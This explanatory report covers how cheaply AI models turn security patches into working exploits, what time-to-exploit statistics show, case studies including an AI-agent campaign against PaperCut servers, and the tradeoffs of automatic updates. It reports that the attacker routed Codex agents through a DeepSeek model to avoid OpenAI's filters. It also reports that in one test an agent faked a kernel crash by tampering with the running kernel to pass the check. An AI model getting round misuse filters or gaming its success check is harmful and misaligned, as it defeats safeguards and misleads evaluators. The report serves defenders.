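The cost of a successful run is a poor guide to what an attacker pays, because the attacker also pays for the failures. The expected cost per working exploit is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. In ExploitGym, an attempt with GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 on average and 120 of 898 attempts succeeded, so:

$$\frac{\$34.55}{120/898} \approx \$259$$

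The successful runs by themselves cost only $22.99 on average, less than a tenth of that.

This calculation assumes that the attacker's flaws are about as hard to exploit as those in the test, that the attacker also starts with an input that triggers each flaw, and that the defences are off. It counts only the cost of the model, not wages or equipment. With the defences on, 21 exploits still worked. If an attempt costs the same and none of the other flaws becomes exploitable, the expected cost rises to about $1,480.

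The same division gives very different results for the other tests:

| Test and model | What counted as success | Cost per flaw tried | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | Working exploit, mostly web applications | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 |
| Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Crash of the Linux kernel | $4.02 | 56% | About $7 |
| Lee and Brumley, Mythos Preview | Full control in V8, defences on | $612 for three runs | 44% | About $1,390 |

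For Windows, Xiao and colleagues report $15,700 for eight exploits, or about $2,000 each. Going from a crash to full control therefore seems to raise the cost from a few dollars to one or two thousand, which is still cheap for a criminal group. Fang and colleagues put the cost of a human expert at $25 per exploit, but they assumed the work would take half an hour at $50 an hour, which is not realistic for a kernel or a browser.

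As attempts get cheaper, attackers no longer have to guess which patched flaws are worth trying to exploit. At GPT-5.5's ExploitGym rates, trying 100 flaws would cost about $3,500 and produce around 13 exploits. The failed attempts would take very little of anyone's time, since a program can check whether an exploit works. This makes it practical to try less promising flaws too. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash through 13 of those 14, and it gained full control through one rated unlikely.

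Cheap attempts are less useful to an attacker who needs an exploit for one particular flaw. Pu and colleagues ran their agent on all 100 kernel flaws a second time, then kept repeating the ones that had failed. The number of flaws exploited rose from 56 to 63 after the second run and 64 after the third, then stopped rising. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of success, three attempts would have produced about 91. Most of the remaining flaws were beyond that model's ability, regardless of the number of attempts.

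Giving a model more time per attempt can help more than giving it more attempts, at least if the model is strong. When ExploitGym extended the time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits, while the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 had found nearly all of its exploits in the first half hour.

### Why some flaws are easier than others

CVE-Genie reproduced only 45% of the flaws in web applications, compared with 73% of those in software libraries. Many of the failures had little to do with the exploit. Some applications had poor installation instructions, and some attacks needed clicks in a graphical interface, which CVE-Genie could not perform. Attackers usually target websites that are already installed, although a private copy to practise on is still useful. The 45% figure therefore probably underestimates how many such flaws a model could exploit.

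In Pu and colleagues' test, the agent's success rate varied widely by type of memory-corruption flaw. It crashed the kernel with only 29% of race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, but with 65% of other flaws. Among those other flaws, it succeeded with 13 of 15 in which the program reads or writes past the end of a piece of memory. It succeeded with 36 of 60 use-after-free and double-free flaws, in which the program uses memory it has already released or releases the same memory twice. These were probably harder because the agent has to track what happens to a piece of memory over time.

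The type of flaw may matter less as models improve. In ExploitBench, the public models did best on one class of flaw in WebAssembly, a compact format for code that runs in browsers, and made little progress on flaws in the part of V8 that compiles JavaScript while it runs. Mythos Preview gained full control through both kinds of flaw.

Compiled code gives less protection than one might expect. Mythos Preview caused crashes with a slightly larger share of the Windows flaws than of the Firefox flaws, even though it had no source code for Windows. It did have the advisory for each Windows flaw and files published by Microsoft that match function names to places in the compiled program. The missing source code may have mattered more for a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows, though several of its Windows attempts came close.

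Results also differ partly because the tests checked exploits differently. In four of Pu and colleagues' runs, the agent faked a crash by using a debugging tool to tamper with the running kernel, and the researchers counted these as failures. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a study of exploits written from the patches for 190 JavaScript flaws, corrected an existing checker that had accepted some exploits that did not work. Lee and Brumley were stricter, requiring an exploit to succeed in three rounds with a different memory layout each time.

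### A test machine and a defended network

In nearly all of these tests, the model already had the right version of the software and could crash it any number of times. On a real network, repeated crashes may alert the machine's administrator. Xiao and colleagues point out that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources, and their test did not measure these steps.

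Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, tries to get closer to real conditions in its FrontierCyber test by using real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Some of these challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, so they can be harder than exploiting an n-day.

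Attackers also need a capable model that will do the work. The ExploitGym researchers had special permission to run the models without the companies' filters against misuse. When they switched OpenAI's normal filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of the attempts before the model had used any tools, and none of the remaining attempts made progress towards an exploit. These filters do not apply to models that attackers run on their own machines, as the operator of exploit_agent did with some models. In May, such models were much weaker at this work. GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, exploited four of the 898 flaws.

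## How soon patched flaws are attacked in practice

In tests, the best models can turn a patch for a browser engine into a working exploit in about an hour. Real attackers have mostly taken longer. In the best-documented cases of 2026, the first known attacks came a few hours to a few days after the flaws became public. Attackers used many other flaws before a patch existed. For more than 99% of the flaws disclosed this year, though, nobody has reported an attack.

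### The mean time to exploit

The mean time to exploit published by Google's analysts fell from 63 days in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*) to −1 day in 2024 (AlgeriaTech). In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, Google Cloud gives the latest figure, an estimated −7 days for 2025.

Analysts calculate the mean time to exploit across all flaws with known attacks. Zero-days count as negative numbers, so enough of them can make the mean negative.

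Suppose attackers used five flaws in a year. They first attacked three of them 10, 5 and 3 days after the patch. The other two were zero-days, which they attacked 23 and 30 days before the patch. The mean is then:

$$\frac{10 + 5 + 3 - 23 - 30}{5} = -7 \text{ days}$$

The five flaws' mean of −7 days matches Google's figure for 2025, yet a firm that installed every patch within two days would have been in time for three of them. A mean of −7 days therefore doesn't show that attackers usually have a week's head start, because it combines flaws that quick patching would have dealt with and flaws that had no patch to install.

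The mean can also move when nothing has changed for defenders. If investigators discover that one of the two zero-day attacks began 20 days earlier than they thought, the mean drops to −11 days. It also drops if attackers use more zero-days but exploit patched flaws no faster.

The statistic leaves out flaws that nobody attacked and attacks that nobody noticed. It also covers only the first attack on each flaw, which may have hit a single target, while most organisations have more to fear from later attackers. In 2025, for example, at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day, and Help Net Security reports that three more began exploiting it after Microsoft released patches in late July. An organisation that the first two groups ignored could still have protected itself from the other three by installing the patches.

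### What GTIG counted in 2025 and 2026

The September study by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) avoids some of these problems because it counts exploited flaws instead of averaging the days to exploitation. Markovic (2026) explains in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the study covers disclosures and known attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. GTIG knew of attacks on 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

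GTIG also assigned its own risk rating to each flaw. It rates a flaw as high risk if attackers can exploit it reliably and widely, with direct and notable effects and no major obstacles, according to Greig (2026) of the news site The Record. The number of high-risk flaws with known attacks rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

The two periods differ in length, so the table converts these totals to monthly rates. Subtraction gives the other two rows.

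| Flaws with known attacks, per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| High risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Lower risk (the rest) | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| n-days (the rest) | About 3 | About 7 |

So far, all of the growth in GTIG's numbers is in high-risk flaws. This is a little surprising, since cheap AI labour should make it worthwhile to exploit the lower-risk flaws that skilled people used to skip. Attacks on lower-risk flaws may be harder to notice, or attackers may have enough high-risk flaws to choose from.

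Greig reports that GTIG's researchers attribute the rise to fast exploitation of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", and Markovic writes that they think most of the growth comes from n-days. The table only narrowly supports this, because n-days account for about four of the seven additional flaws a month, and rounding in the zero-day figures could bring that down to half. Still, n-days more than doubled, while zero-days rose by about 40%.

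### Zero-days are a separate problem

Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, describes the rise in zero-days from eight to 11 a month as marginal, but it looks larger next to earlier years. GTIG counted 100 in 2023 and 78 in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*, and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 132, well above the 2023 record.

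August reportedly had 22 zero-days, far more than the months before it. If the average of 11 includes August, the other seven months averaged a little over nine, which is not far above the 2025 level. One bad month does not establish a trend, since several flaws in a single maker's products can cause a month like that.

Installing patches quickly does not protect against the first attacks on a zero-day, because they happen before a patch is available. According to GTIG's figures, about six in ten of the flaws that attackers exploit are zero-days. Making systems hard to reach and detecting intruders quickly help against these first attacks.

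Faster patching helps against attackers who start exploiting a flaw after the patch is released. They usually far outnumber the original attackers, as happened with PaperCut in August.

### PaperCut, August 2026

PaperCut is print management software that many schools, offices and hospitals run on their own servers. On 27 August 2026, its maker announced that attackers were exploiting a flaw in it. There turned out to be two flaws, which together let anyone who could reach the server over the internet run programs on it without logging in. *PaperCut Actively Exploited*, from the security firm Huntress, reports signs of attacks at two of the firm's customers, where the intruders had mostly looked around.

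Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) gives the release time of the first emergency patch as 02:10 on 28 August in eastern Australia (16:10 UTC on 27 August). The later times in the table come from watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day*, which describes attacks on the firm's honeypots (decoy servers meant to attract attackers), and from GreyNoise, which reconstructed the mass campaign almost to the second.

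| Time since the first patch | Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases the first emergency patch |
| About a day | 28 August | Researchers using language models have working exploits; watchTowr finds a way around the first patch and PaperCut releases a second |
| 3 days, 2 hours | 30 August, 18:00 | watchTowr sees the first attack on a honeypot |
| 3 days, 23 hours | 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker behind the later campaign downloads the advisory and the software from before and after the patch |
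| 4 days, 2 hours | 31 August, 18:40 | The same attacker breaks into a first real server, in Australia |
| 4 days, 16 hours | 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign begins |
| 5 days, 24 hours | 2 September, 15:46 | The last known break-in of the campaign |

The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, which ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, but with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the filters on OpenAI's own models did not apply. The agents compared the two versions of PaperCut, wrote an exploit and tested it in a small private network built for the purpose. The first real break-in came just under four hours after they started from an empty folder.

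Once the campaign began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers in total and identified 395 of the organisations running them, in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to educational institutions. The attacker took full control of the Windows network at only 12 organisations, although GreyNoise says the attacker had not followed up on all of the others.

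#### Which installation times would have been early enough

This attacker does not seem to have worked on PaperCut for almost four days after the patch's release, which accounts for most of the delay before the mass campaign. The campaign began 17 hours and 45 minutes after the first download. If it had started when the patch came out, as a system like exploit_agent is built to do, the attacker would have finished the same work by about 10:00 UTC on 28 August.

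The table compares the real campaign with this hypothetical earlier one.

| Patch installed after | In time for the real campaign? | In time if the attacker had started at once? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Yes | Yes, by about 6 hours |
| 2 days | Yes | No |
| 4 days | Yes, by about 16 hours | No |
| 7 days | No | No |
| 14 days | No | No |

So a weekly patching schedule could easily have been too slow. Installing emergency patches within three days would have been fast enough against the real attacker, but much too slow against a quicker one. The hypothetical column may make the defenders' position look slightly worse than it would have been, because the real attacker searched for exploits that others had published, and there would have been fewer of those on the first day. By 31 August, Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing defences, had a module for these flaws, according to Rapid7.

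PaperCut released a third emergency patch, and on 1 September Rapid7 warned that anyone with only the first or second was not fully protected. Nobody has reported whether the second patch would have stopped this attacker. An administrator who installed only the first patch, within an hour, may have fared worse than one who took two days and installed the second.

Many organisations patched quickly. Paganini (2026), in *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch*, reports that 47% of the installations researchers were tracking were still unpatched on 30 August. About half therefore had a patch within three days, which is impressive for software that often runs in schools during the summer. The unpatched installations still gave the campaign enough targets.

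By the end of 1 September, the attacker had broken into a little over 223 servers, about half the eventual total. An administrator who installed an effective patch that night could still have protected a server that had not yet been breached.

### Two PHP flaws, October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, patched two flaws. People then reportedly published hundreds of supposed exploits, most of which did not work.

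These are very probably the PHP2Shell flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), published on 25 October, describes attacks on two PHP flaws. The number of flaws and the dates fit, although the article does not give the patch date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | PHP's developers release the patch |
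| The days that followed | Hundreds of supposed exploits appear, most of them useless |
| By 25 October | The Hacker News reports continuing attempts to exploit PHP2Shell |
| Later | A security team withdraws its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency |

That last claim came from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It had reported that attackers, apparently with the help of AI agents, reached password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) within two hours of exploiting PHP2Shell. Unit 42 still says the attack took place and that the agency was running a vulnerable PHP application, but it can no longer confirm that the attackers got in through these flaws.

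The retraction also matters for the statistics, because time to exploit depends on somebody deciding that a break-in was the first use of a flaw, and here a well-equipped team got that wrong at first. In the same article, the security firm CYFIRMA says that a group it links to North Korea with "moderate confidence" was slowly scanning 216 unpatched or only partly protected hosts. Scanning is a sign of attackers' interest, but it doesn't count as a break-in.

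The many broken exploits also make it harder for defenders to judge the threat. Counting published exploits would make PHP2Shell look like an emergency within days, whether or not any of them worked. Someone has to test them to find out, and the few that work are easy to miss among the rest. AI makes it easy to write code that looks like an exploit, so defenders should probably expect more broken ones.

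### WordPress and other fast cases

Among the main cases, the flaw attacked soonest was CVE-2026-87902, a critical WordPress flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a website without logging in. Attacks began within hours of its public disclosure, according to *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026), published on 24 September. A site could therefore be compromised overnight, before its owner knew of the flaw.

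However, disclosure and patch do not always come at the same time. Attentive owners had more than a few hours if the maker released the patch days before the details became public, and less if the details came first. "Within hours of disclosure" therefore gives an upper limit on how long attackers needed after the details came out, but it does not give the time from patch to exploit.

Other recent cases vary a good deal:

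| Flaw in | First known attack |
|---|---|
| Marimo | 9 hours, 41 minutes after disclosure |
| Langflow, a tool for building AI agents | 20 hours after disclosure |
| BeyondTrust remote-access software | Within 4 days of disclosure |
| WP Rocket, a WordPress plugin | Days after the patch |

The times for Marimo and Langflow come from Digital Today. GTIG supplied the time for BeyondTrust, which five more groups of attackers exploited within a week of disclosure. In the most recent case, Arghire (2026) reported on 1 December in *Critical WordPress WP Rocket Vulnerability Exploited Days After Patching* that attackers were using CVE-2026-125812 to run code on websites.

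These cases made the news, and a flaw attacked after five weeks rarely does, so they show how fast attackers can be but not how fast they usually are. None of the attacks came within minutes of the patch.

### Most flaws are never attacked

GTIG knew of attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. If that rate held for August, attackers would use about 25 of the month's 10,740 flaws. If a firm could tell which patches mattered, rushing to install every patch would waste nearly all of its effort.

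The true share is certainly higher than 0.23%, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers had little time to exploit flaws disclosed in August before the study ended. Counting methods also differ. A report on longform.social cites 884 exploited flaws from the security firm VulnCheck, apparently for 2025, when GTIG counted 127. VulnCheck may have included older flaws that attackers began exploiting that year. But even if the real share were seven times GTIG's, it would be below 2%.

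Some flaws stay useful to attackers for years. At certain PaperCut victims, the attacker's agents took over the whole network through two Windows flaws with CVE numbers from 2021, which the owners had still not patched. In July 2025, CISA added a PaperCut flaw from 2023 to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to *An old PaperCut bug is now being actively exploited by hackers* (Çıtak, 2025). Organisations with patches missing from years ago would do better to install those before trying to cut the time for new ones from a week to a day.

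Many intruders get in by stealing a password or deceiving an employee over the phone (voice phishing), without exploiting a flaw. ComplexDiscovery reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the cases where Mandiant could identify the entry method, and that IBM's figure was 40%. According to Mandiant, exploits were still the most common way in, followed by voice phishing. In cloud systems, voice phishing came first, at 23%.

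Roughly two-thirds of Mandiant's cases with a known starting point therefore began in a way that no patch would have prevented. Faster patching could have stopped only part of the remaining third, because some of those cases began with zero-days. However, Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations of targeted attacks, which are unlikely to include a small school with an unpatched print server. Attacks on such schools may well begin with a known flaw more often.

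### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

AI can explain very little of the long fall in time to exploit. The mean fell by 64 days between 2018 and 2024, and by only six more in 2025. In 2024, most of the models that Fang and colleagues tested could not exploit any flaw. Errata Security's 2008 estimate suggests that skilled people were already fast long before then.

One likely reason for the earlier fall is that attackers used more zero-days, which lowers the mean even if nobody works faster. Another likely reason is that attackers share exploits more, so some groups don't need time to write their own, with or without AI. According to the report on longform.social, GTIG noticed a growing number of groups linked to China using the same zero-days, which suggests that they pass exploits around or develop them together.

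The rise in exploited flaws during 2026 is harder to explain, because several things changed at once. Attackers had more flaws to choose from. GTIG's numbers imply about 61,000 disclosures in eight months, or 7,600 a month, about 50% more than in January. If January was typical of 2025, disclosures grew by about 50% and exploited flaws by about 66%. Much of the growth in attacks could then come from attackers exploiting roughly the same small share of a larger number of flaws. High-risk disclosures grew even faster, from 131 in January to 350 in August, as Woollacott reports.

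AI is partly responsible for that supply because security researchers now use it to find flaws, and each one they report leads to a patch that attackers can study. An AI agent from the firm Hacktron found the BeyondTrust flaw that attackers were using four days after its disclosure. Half of the flaws that GTIG thinks AI discovered would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG attributes this difference largely to where researchers point their tools. GTIG also says that public records miss many AI discoveries because CVE entries have no standard label for them.

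Better detection probably also explains some of the fall in measured time to exploit. watchTowr alone runs hundreds of decoy systems, and having more of them helps somebody notice a first attack sooner. That would shorten the measured time even if attackers kept the same pace. But GTIG keeps discovering past incidents, so its counts for the latest months are likely to rise. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of either effect.

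GTIG's tentative explanation is that attackers find AI more useful for exploiting patched flaws than for finding zero-days. This fits the pattern in the data, but the counts alone cannot confirm it because they don't show whether a person or a model wrote each exploit.

Files left behind by attackers are better evidence. The many files from the PaperCut campaign suggest that AI increased the size of the attack more than its speed. Other people had working exploits well before this attacker started. On one of watchTowr's honeypots, an intruder installed a backdoor at 03:44 UTC on 31 August, 11 hours before the AI agents had downloaded anything. The intruder's first attempt had failed, but they had fixed it in less than an hour. The pauses between later commands suggested that a person was reading the output. watchTowr does not say whether that person used AI to help write the exploit.

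The AI-assisted attacker stood out for the number of victims. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on files from the attacker's exposed server, describes a run on 1 September with 517 targets. The tools could work on 200 targets at a time and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. Attacks on 291 targets failed, and a file listed them by cause so that the next attempt could address the problem. The notes also recorded the next steps, so a later session could resume where the last one had stopped.

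None of this required a new technique. Blackpoint concludes that AI mainly reduced the human work of developing the exploit, fixing it and keeping track of hundreds of targets. In the SC Media magazine article *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, GreyNoise similarly says that agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". A skilled team could have written the exploit just as quickly, but would have needed many more people to attack hundreds of organisations in two days.

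## Automatic updates and how they can fail

When the mass attack on PaperCut servers began, the first patch had been out for more than four and a half days, but the owners of unpatched servers still had to hear about it, find the time and install it. A system that updates itself doesn't need its owner to do any of this, even during the school holidays. Turning on automatic updates wherever a system can safely use them is therefore the first step for any defender. Automatic updates will often be too slow for an exploit that is ready within minutes, but they can cut a delay of weeks to about a day.

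Since 2024, automatic updates have crashed millions of machines, delivered attackers' code and opened a security gap during installation. All of these problems can be remedied without going back to installing every update by hand.

### How systems update themselves

Most automatic updates follow much the same steps. A program on the device periodically checks the maker's server for a newer version. If there is one, the program downloads it, checks the digital signature to confirm that the file came from the maker and that nobody has changed it since, and then installs it. The delay before each step varies from one update system to another.

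| System | How it usually updates | What delays the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Downloads the update over Wi-Fi and installs it overnight while charging | The maker's staged rollout, a flat battery, a model that is too old |
| Browser | Downloads the new version in the background | The user has to restart the browser |
| Windows desktop | Downloads and installs a monthly security update | The restart, and company policies that hold updates back |
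| WordPress site | Checks about twice a day and installs security releases of WordPress itself | Plugins and themes update themselves only if the owner has turned this on |
| Cloud service | The provider updates its own servers | The provider's schedule; customers must still patch most servers they rent and run themselves |

Checking for updates adds little delay. A device that checks every 12 hours detects a patch an average of six hours after its release. WordPress normally runs its scheduled checks only when somebody visits the site, so a site with few visitors can take longer.

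A *staged rollout*, in which the maker sends an update to a small group first and to everyone else if nothing breaks, can take much longer. In 2022 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told a customer that iPhones with automatic updates might get a new version one to four weeks after it came out. People who looked for it in the settings could get it immediately. Checking by hand is therefore worthwhile for an urgent patch, even on a phone that updates itself.

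A laptop that has been switched off for a month misses that month's patches, and when it is switched on again it is vulnerable until it installs them. Old software is a longer-lasting problem. WordPress supports only its newest version, but it also provides security fixes for versions as old as 4.7 "as a courtesy". With release 7.0.3, the fixes for older versions were due to follow as they became ready. Until an older version gets its fix, attackers can study the patch for the new version and use what they learn to attack sites running the older one.

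### Shorter waits since 2025

*Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) explains that Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023. In September 2026, Chrome also began releasing a new version every two weeks. Google says Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are adopting the faster pace too. Companies that find this too quick can choose Chrome's Extended Stable version, which stays on an eight-week cycle, but Google calls the two-week version the most secure choice and recommends it for most business users. According to Windows Report's *Google Chrome Doubles Its Release Pace With a Two-Week Cycle*, users may see more restart prompts and should follow them.

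Microsoft has removed the need for some restarts. A *hotpatch* changes Windows code while it is running, so the protection starts as soon as the update is installed. *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026) announced that from May 2026 eligible devices in Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service for organisations, would get hotpatches unless the administrator opted out. Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch is enabling hotpatch updates by default* puts the average time saved at three to five days.

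Microsoft planned for hotpatch-enabled devices to restart for updates in only four months a year, January, April, July and October. Microsoft's *Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update* (2026) added a restart in June and said the next hotpatch would come in August. Microsoft's *September 2026 Windows security update requires a restart for hotpatch-enabled devices* (2026) added another in September, because some of that month's fixes changed parts of Windows that need a restart. Going by these notices, devices needed a restart in four of the seven months from May to November. An organisation that relies on hotpatching therefore still needs a rule that makes people restart their devices.

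### Evidence that automatic updates help

Microsoft reports that 81% of its own devices enrolled in hotpatching have the month's patches within 24 hours of release, and 90% within five days. Previously, the company took up to nine months to reach 95%, despite a target of 30 days. The figures are not quite comparable because the new ones stop at 90%. They also come from the company that sells the product, and enrolled devices are probably newer and better managed than the rest. Still, these differences can't explain all of the drop from months to days.

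Two WordPress flaws from July 2026, together known as wp2shell, give some evidence that installing patches quickly prevents break-ins. Combined, they let anyone take over a site without logging in. (They are unrelated to October's PHP2Shell.) WordPress released the patch on Friday 17 July and forced it onto affected sites wherever it could.

*wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), by the WordPress firewall maker Wordfence, records the first suspicious requests at 23:29 UTC that Friday and the first clear attempt to exploit one of the flaws 13 minutes later. Mass attacks followed on Saturday. Few owners of small websites would have installed a patch by hand on a Friday evening.

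Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports that the firm's firewall blocked more than 11 million exploit attempts. The count covers only sites with the paid version, a small percentage of its users, so the true total must have been far larger. Yet the firm did not see the rise in compromised sites and calls for help that usually follows a serious flaw in such widely used software.

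Wordfence gives the forced updates part of the credit. It also helped that few major versions of WordPress had the flaws and that hosting companies received firewall rules before or alongside the patch. Nobody compared similar sites with and without automatic updates, so how much each measure contributed is unknown. Sites using the free version of Wordfence did not get its firewall rule until 16 August. Unless their hosting company protected them, they had only the update to rely on for the first 30 days.

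Wordfence also advises owners to check that the update went through. An automatic update can fail because the disk is full or the file permissions are wrong, and an owner who trusts it may not check for months.

### CrowdStrike and the update that crashed everything

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors company computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

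The update was a file of detection rules, with no new program code. The rules used 21 fields of data, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing field, it read memory it should not have, and because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the whole machine crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing at every startup before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair large numbers of them one by one.

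Many customers had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind the newest, so that others would run into any problems first. But that setting applied only to the program, and the rule files went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing the rule files in stages and has given customers some control over when they receive them.

An organisation should therefore ask software makers which kinds of update their software's settings cover. It also needs a way to repair machines that no longer start. In 2025 Microsoft added Quick Machine Recovery to Windows 11, which lets such a machine connect to the internet from its recovery system and download a fix. For a website, the equivalent is a recent backup. *WordPress 7.1.5* (Dubey, 2026) treats keeping one as the habit that makes automatic updates safe.

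### A staged rollout in numbers

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of its customers' machines for the first two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would have had to wait, and when an update is a security patch, machines stay vulnerable until they receive it.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 machines. It installs a patch on 1% of them immediately, brings the total up to 10% after 24 hours, and patches the rest 48 hours after that. So 100 machines have no delay, 900 have a delay of 24 hours and 9,000 have a delay of 72 hours. The average delay per machine is:

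$$0.01 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 24 + 0.90 \times 72 \approx 67 \text{ hours}$$

Nearly all of this comes from the last group. If the firm cuts the waits to two and four hours, the last group gets the patch after six hours and the average falls to 5.6 hours.

The table compares the two plans with sending the patch to everyone at once. In the last three rows, the patch is faulty and breaks every machine that receives it until somebody notices and stops the rollout.

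| | All at once | Short stages | Long stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 0 | 5.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Average exposure if an exploit exists after 15 minutes | 0 | 5.3 hours | 66.7 hours |
| Average exposure if an exploit exists after one day | 0 | 0 | 43.2 hours |
| Machines broken if the fault shows after 1 hour | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines broken if the fault shows after 5 hours | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
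| Machines broken if the fault shows after 12 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Short stages are enough to catch a crash like CrowdStrike's, which anybody would notice within the hour, but not a fault that appears only when the accounts department runs its figures the next morning. The long plan catches that fault, but leaves most machines exposed for about three days if the exploit comes quickly. Both plans would have been in time for the real PaperCut campaign, but only the short plan would have been in time for an attacker who started work when the patch came out.

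The choice depends on how likely a break-in is. Suppose that one patch in 200 has the kind of fault that takes 12 hours to show, and that each broken machine costs $50 to repair. The short plan breaks 9,900 more machines than the long one, so its extra cost per patch is on average:

$$\frac{9{,}900 \times \$50}{200} = \$2{,}475$$

If a break-in would cost the firm $500,000, the short plan is cheaper whenever the longer wait would raise the chance of a break-in by more than about half a percentage point. The wait could easily add that much risk for a serious flaw in a server that anyone on the internet can reach, but it almost certainly wouldn't for a minor flaw in a drawing program, since attackers use so few flaws.

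These figures are invented, so an organisation would have to use its own. The repair cost matters most because it ranges from almost nothing for machines that can roll back an update by themselves to very high for a hospital scanner.

The size and makeup of the first group also affect which faults it reveals. A fault that affects one machine in 500 has an 18% chance of appearing among the first 100 machines ($1 - 0.998^{100}$), and about an 86% chance among the first 1,000. A group of 100 office laptops won't reveal a fault that affects only servers. It helps to include a few machines of every type, and to put those that face the internet in an early group, since waiting is riskiest for them. Windows Autopatch sends updates to groups of devices in turn and can pause them or roll them back, according to Petri's *Microsoft to Enable Hotpatch Security Updates by Default in Windows Autopatch*.

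### A gap that opened during the update

In October 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in WordPress's updater, CVE-2026-119977, to attack sites while they were updating. The Hacker News' *Installing the Fix for an Exploited WordPress Flaw Can Expose Some Sites* (2026) explains how the flaw worked. When WordPress installs a complete new version, it unpacks a copy into a temporary folder, copies the files into place, then deletes the folder. The temporary copy includes the installer, the program that sets up a new site, and on many servers anyone on the internet could reach it. An attacker who guessed the folder's name and reached the installer before WordPress deleted it could end up running code on the server.

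WordPress (2026) released the fix on 28 October in version 7.1.4. Updates now unpack into a temporary folder with a random name, so attackers can't guess where it is. But the update that brings the fix is itself unpacked by the site's old code, so sites running version 5.9 or later used a predictable name one last time. A second part of the fix stops the attacker's settings from replacing the site's real ones. This part already works during that update, because WordPress copies the files with the new code.

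Attackers quickly began trying to exploit the flaw. The Hacker News' *WordPress RCE Flaw Draws Nearly 63,000 Attack Attempts in Just 24 Hours* (2026) reports that Wordfence blocked 62,969 attempts in one day. The number of sites targeted may have been smaller, because attackers can try the same site many times. In laboratory tests the gap lasted only seconds, and an attacker cannot know when a site will update, so the obvious method is to send requests repeatedly. Two of the largest sources did this to small groups of sites for about 14 and a half hours. Sending one request per second to a single site for that long would take 52,200 requests.

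By 4 November the daily count had fallen to 12,632, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Confirms Hackers Exploiting WordPress Core Flaw During Software Upgrades* (2026). CISA had confirmed on 3 November that attackers were exploiting the flaw, but the reports do not give the number of sites they broke into. WordPress rated the flaw's severity as low, while Wordfence gave it 8.1 out of 10, according to Rescana's *WordPress Core 7.1.4 Fixes an Unauthenticated Upgrade-Window Race RCE* (2026). Both ratings are understandable, since an attacker needs considerable luck but gains a lot if the attack works.

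Umut Bayram of Picus Security, who discovered the flaw, recommends blocking web access to the folder wp-content/upgrade before updating. WordPress reads the folder directly from the disk, so updates still work. The block belongs in the web server's configuration or in the site's main folder, because the old updater empties the upgrade folder before unpacking anything and would delete a blocking file placed inside it. A hosting company can set up the block for all its customers at once.

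A site that never updates would avoid this flaw, but it would keep about a dozen other problems that the same release fixed. Postponing the update doesn't remove the gap, because the first update to a fixed version always runs on the old code.

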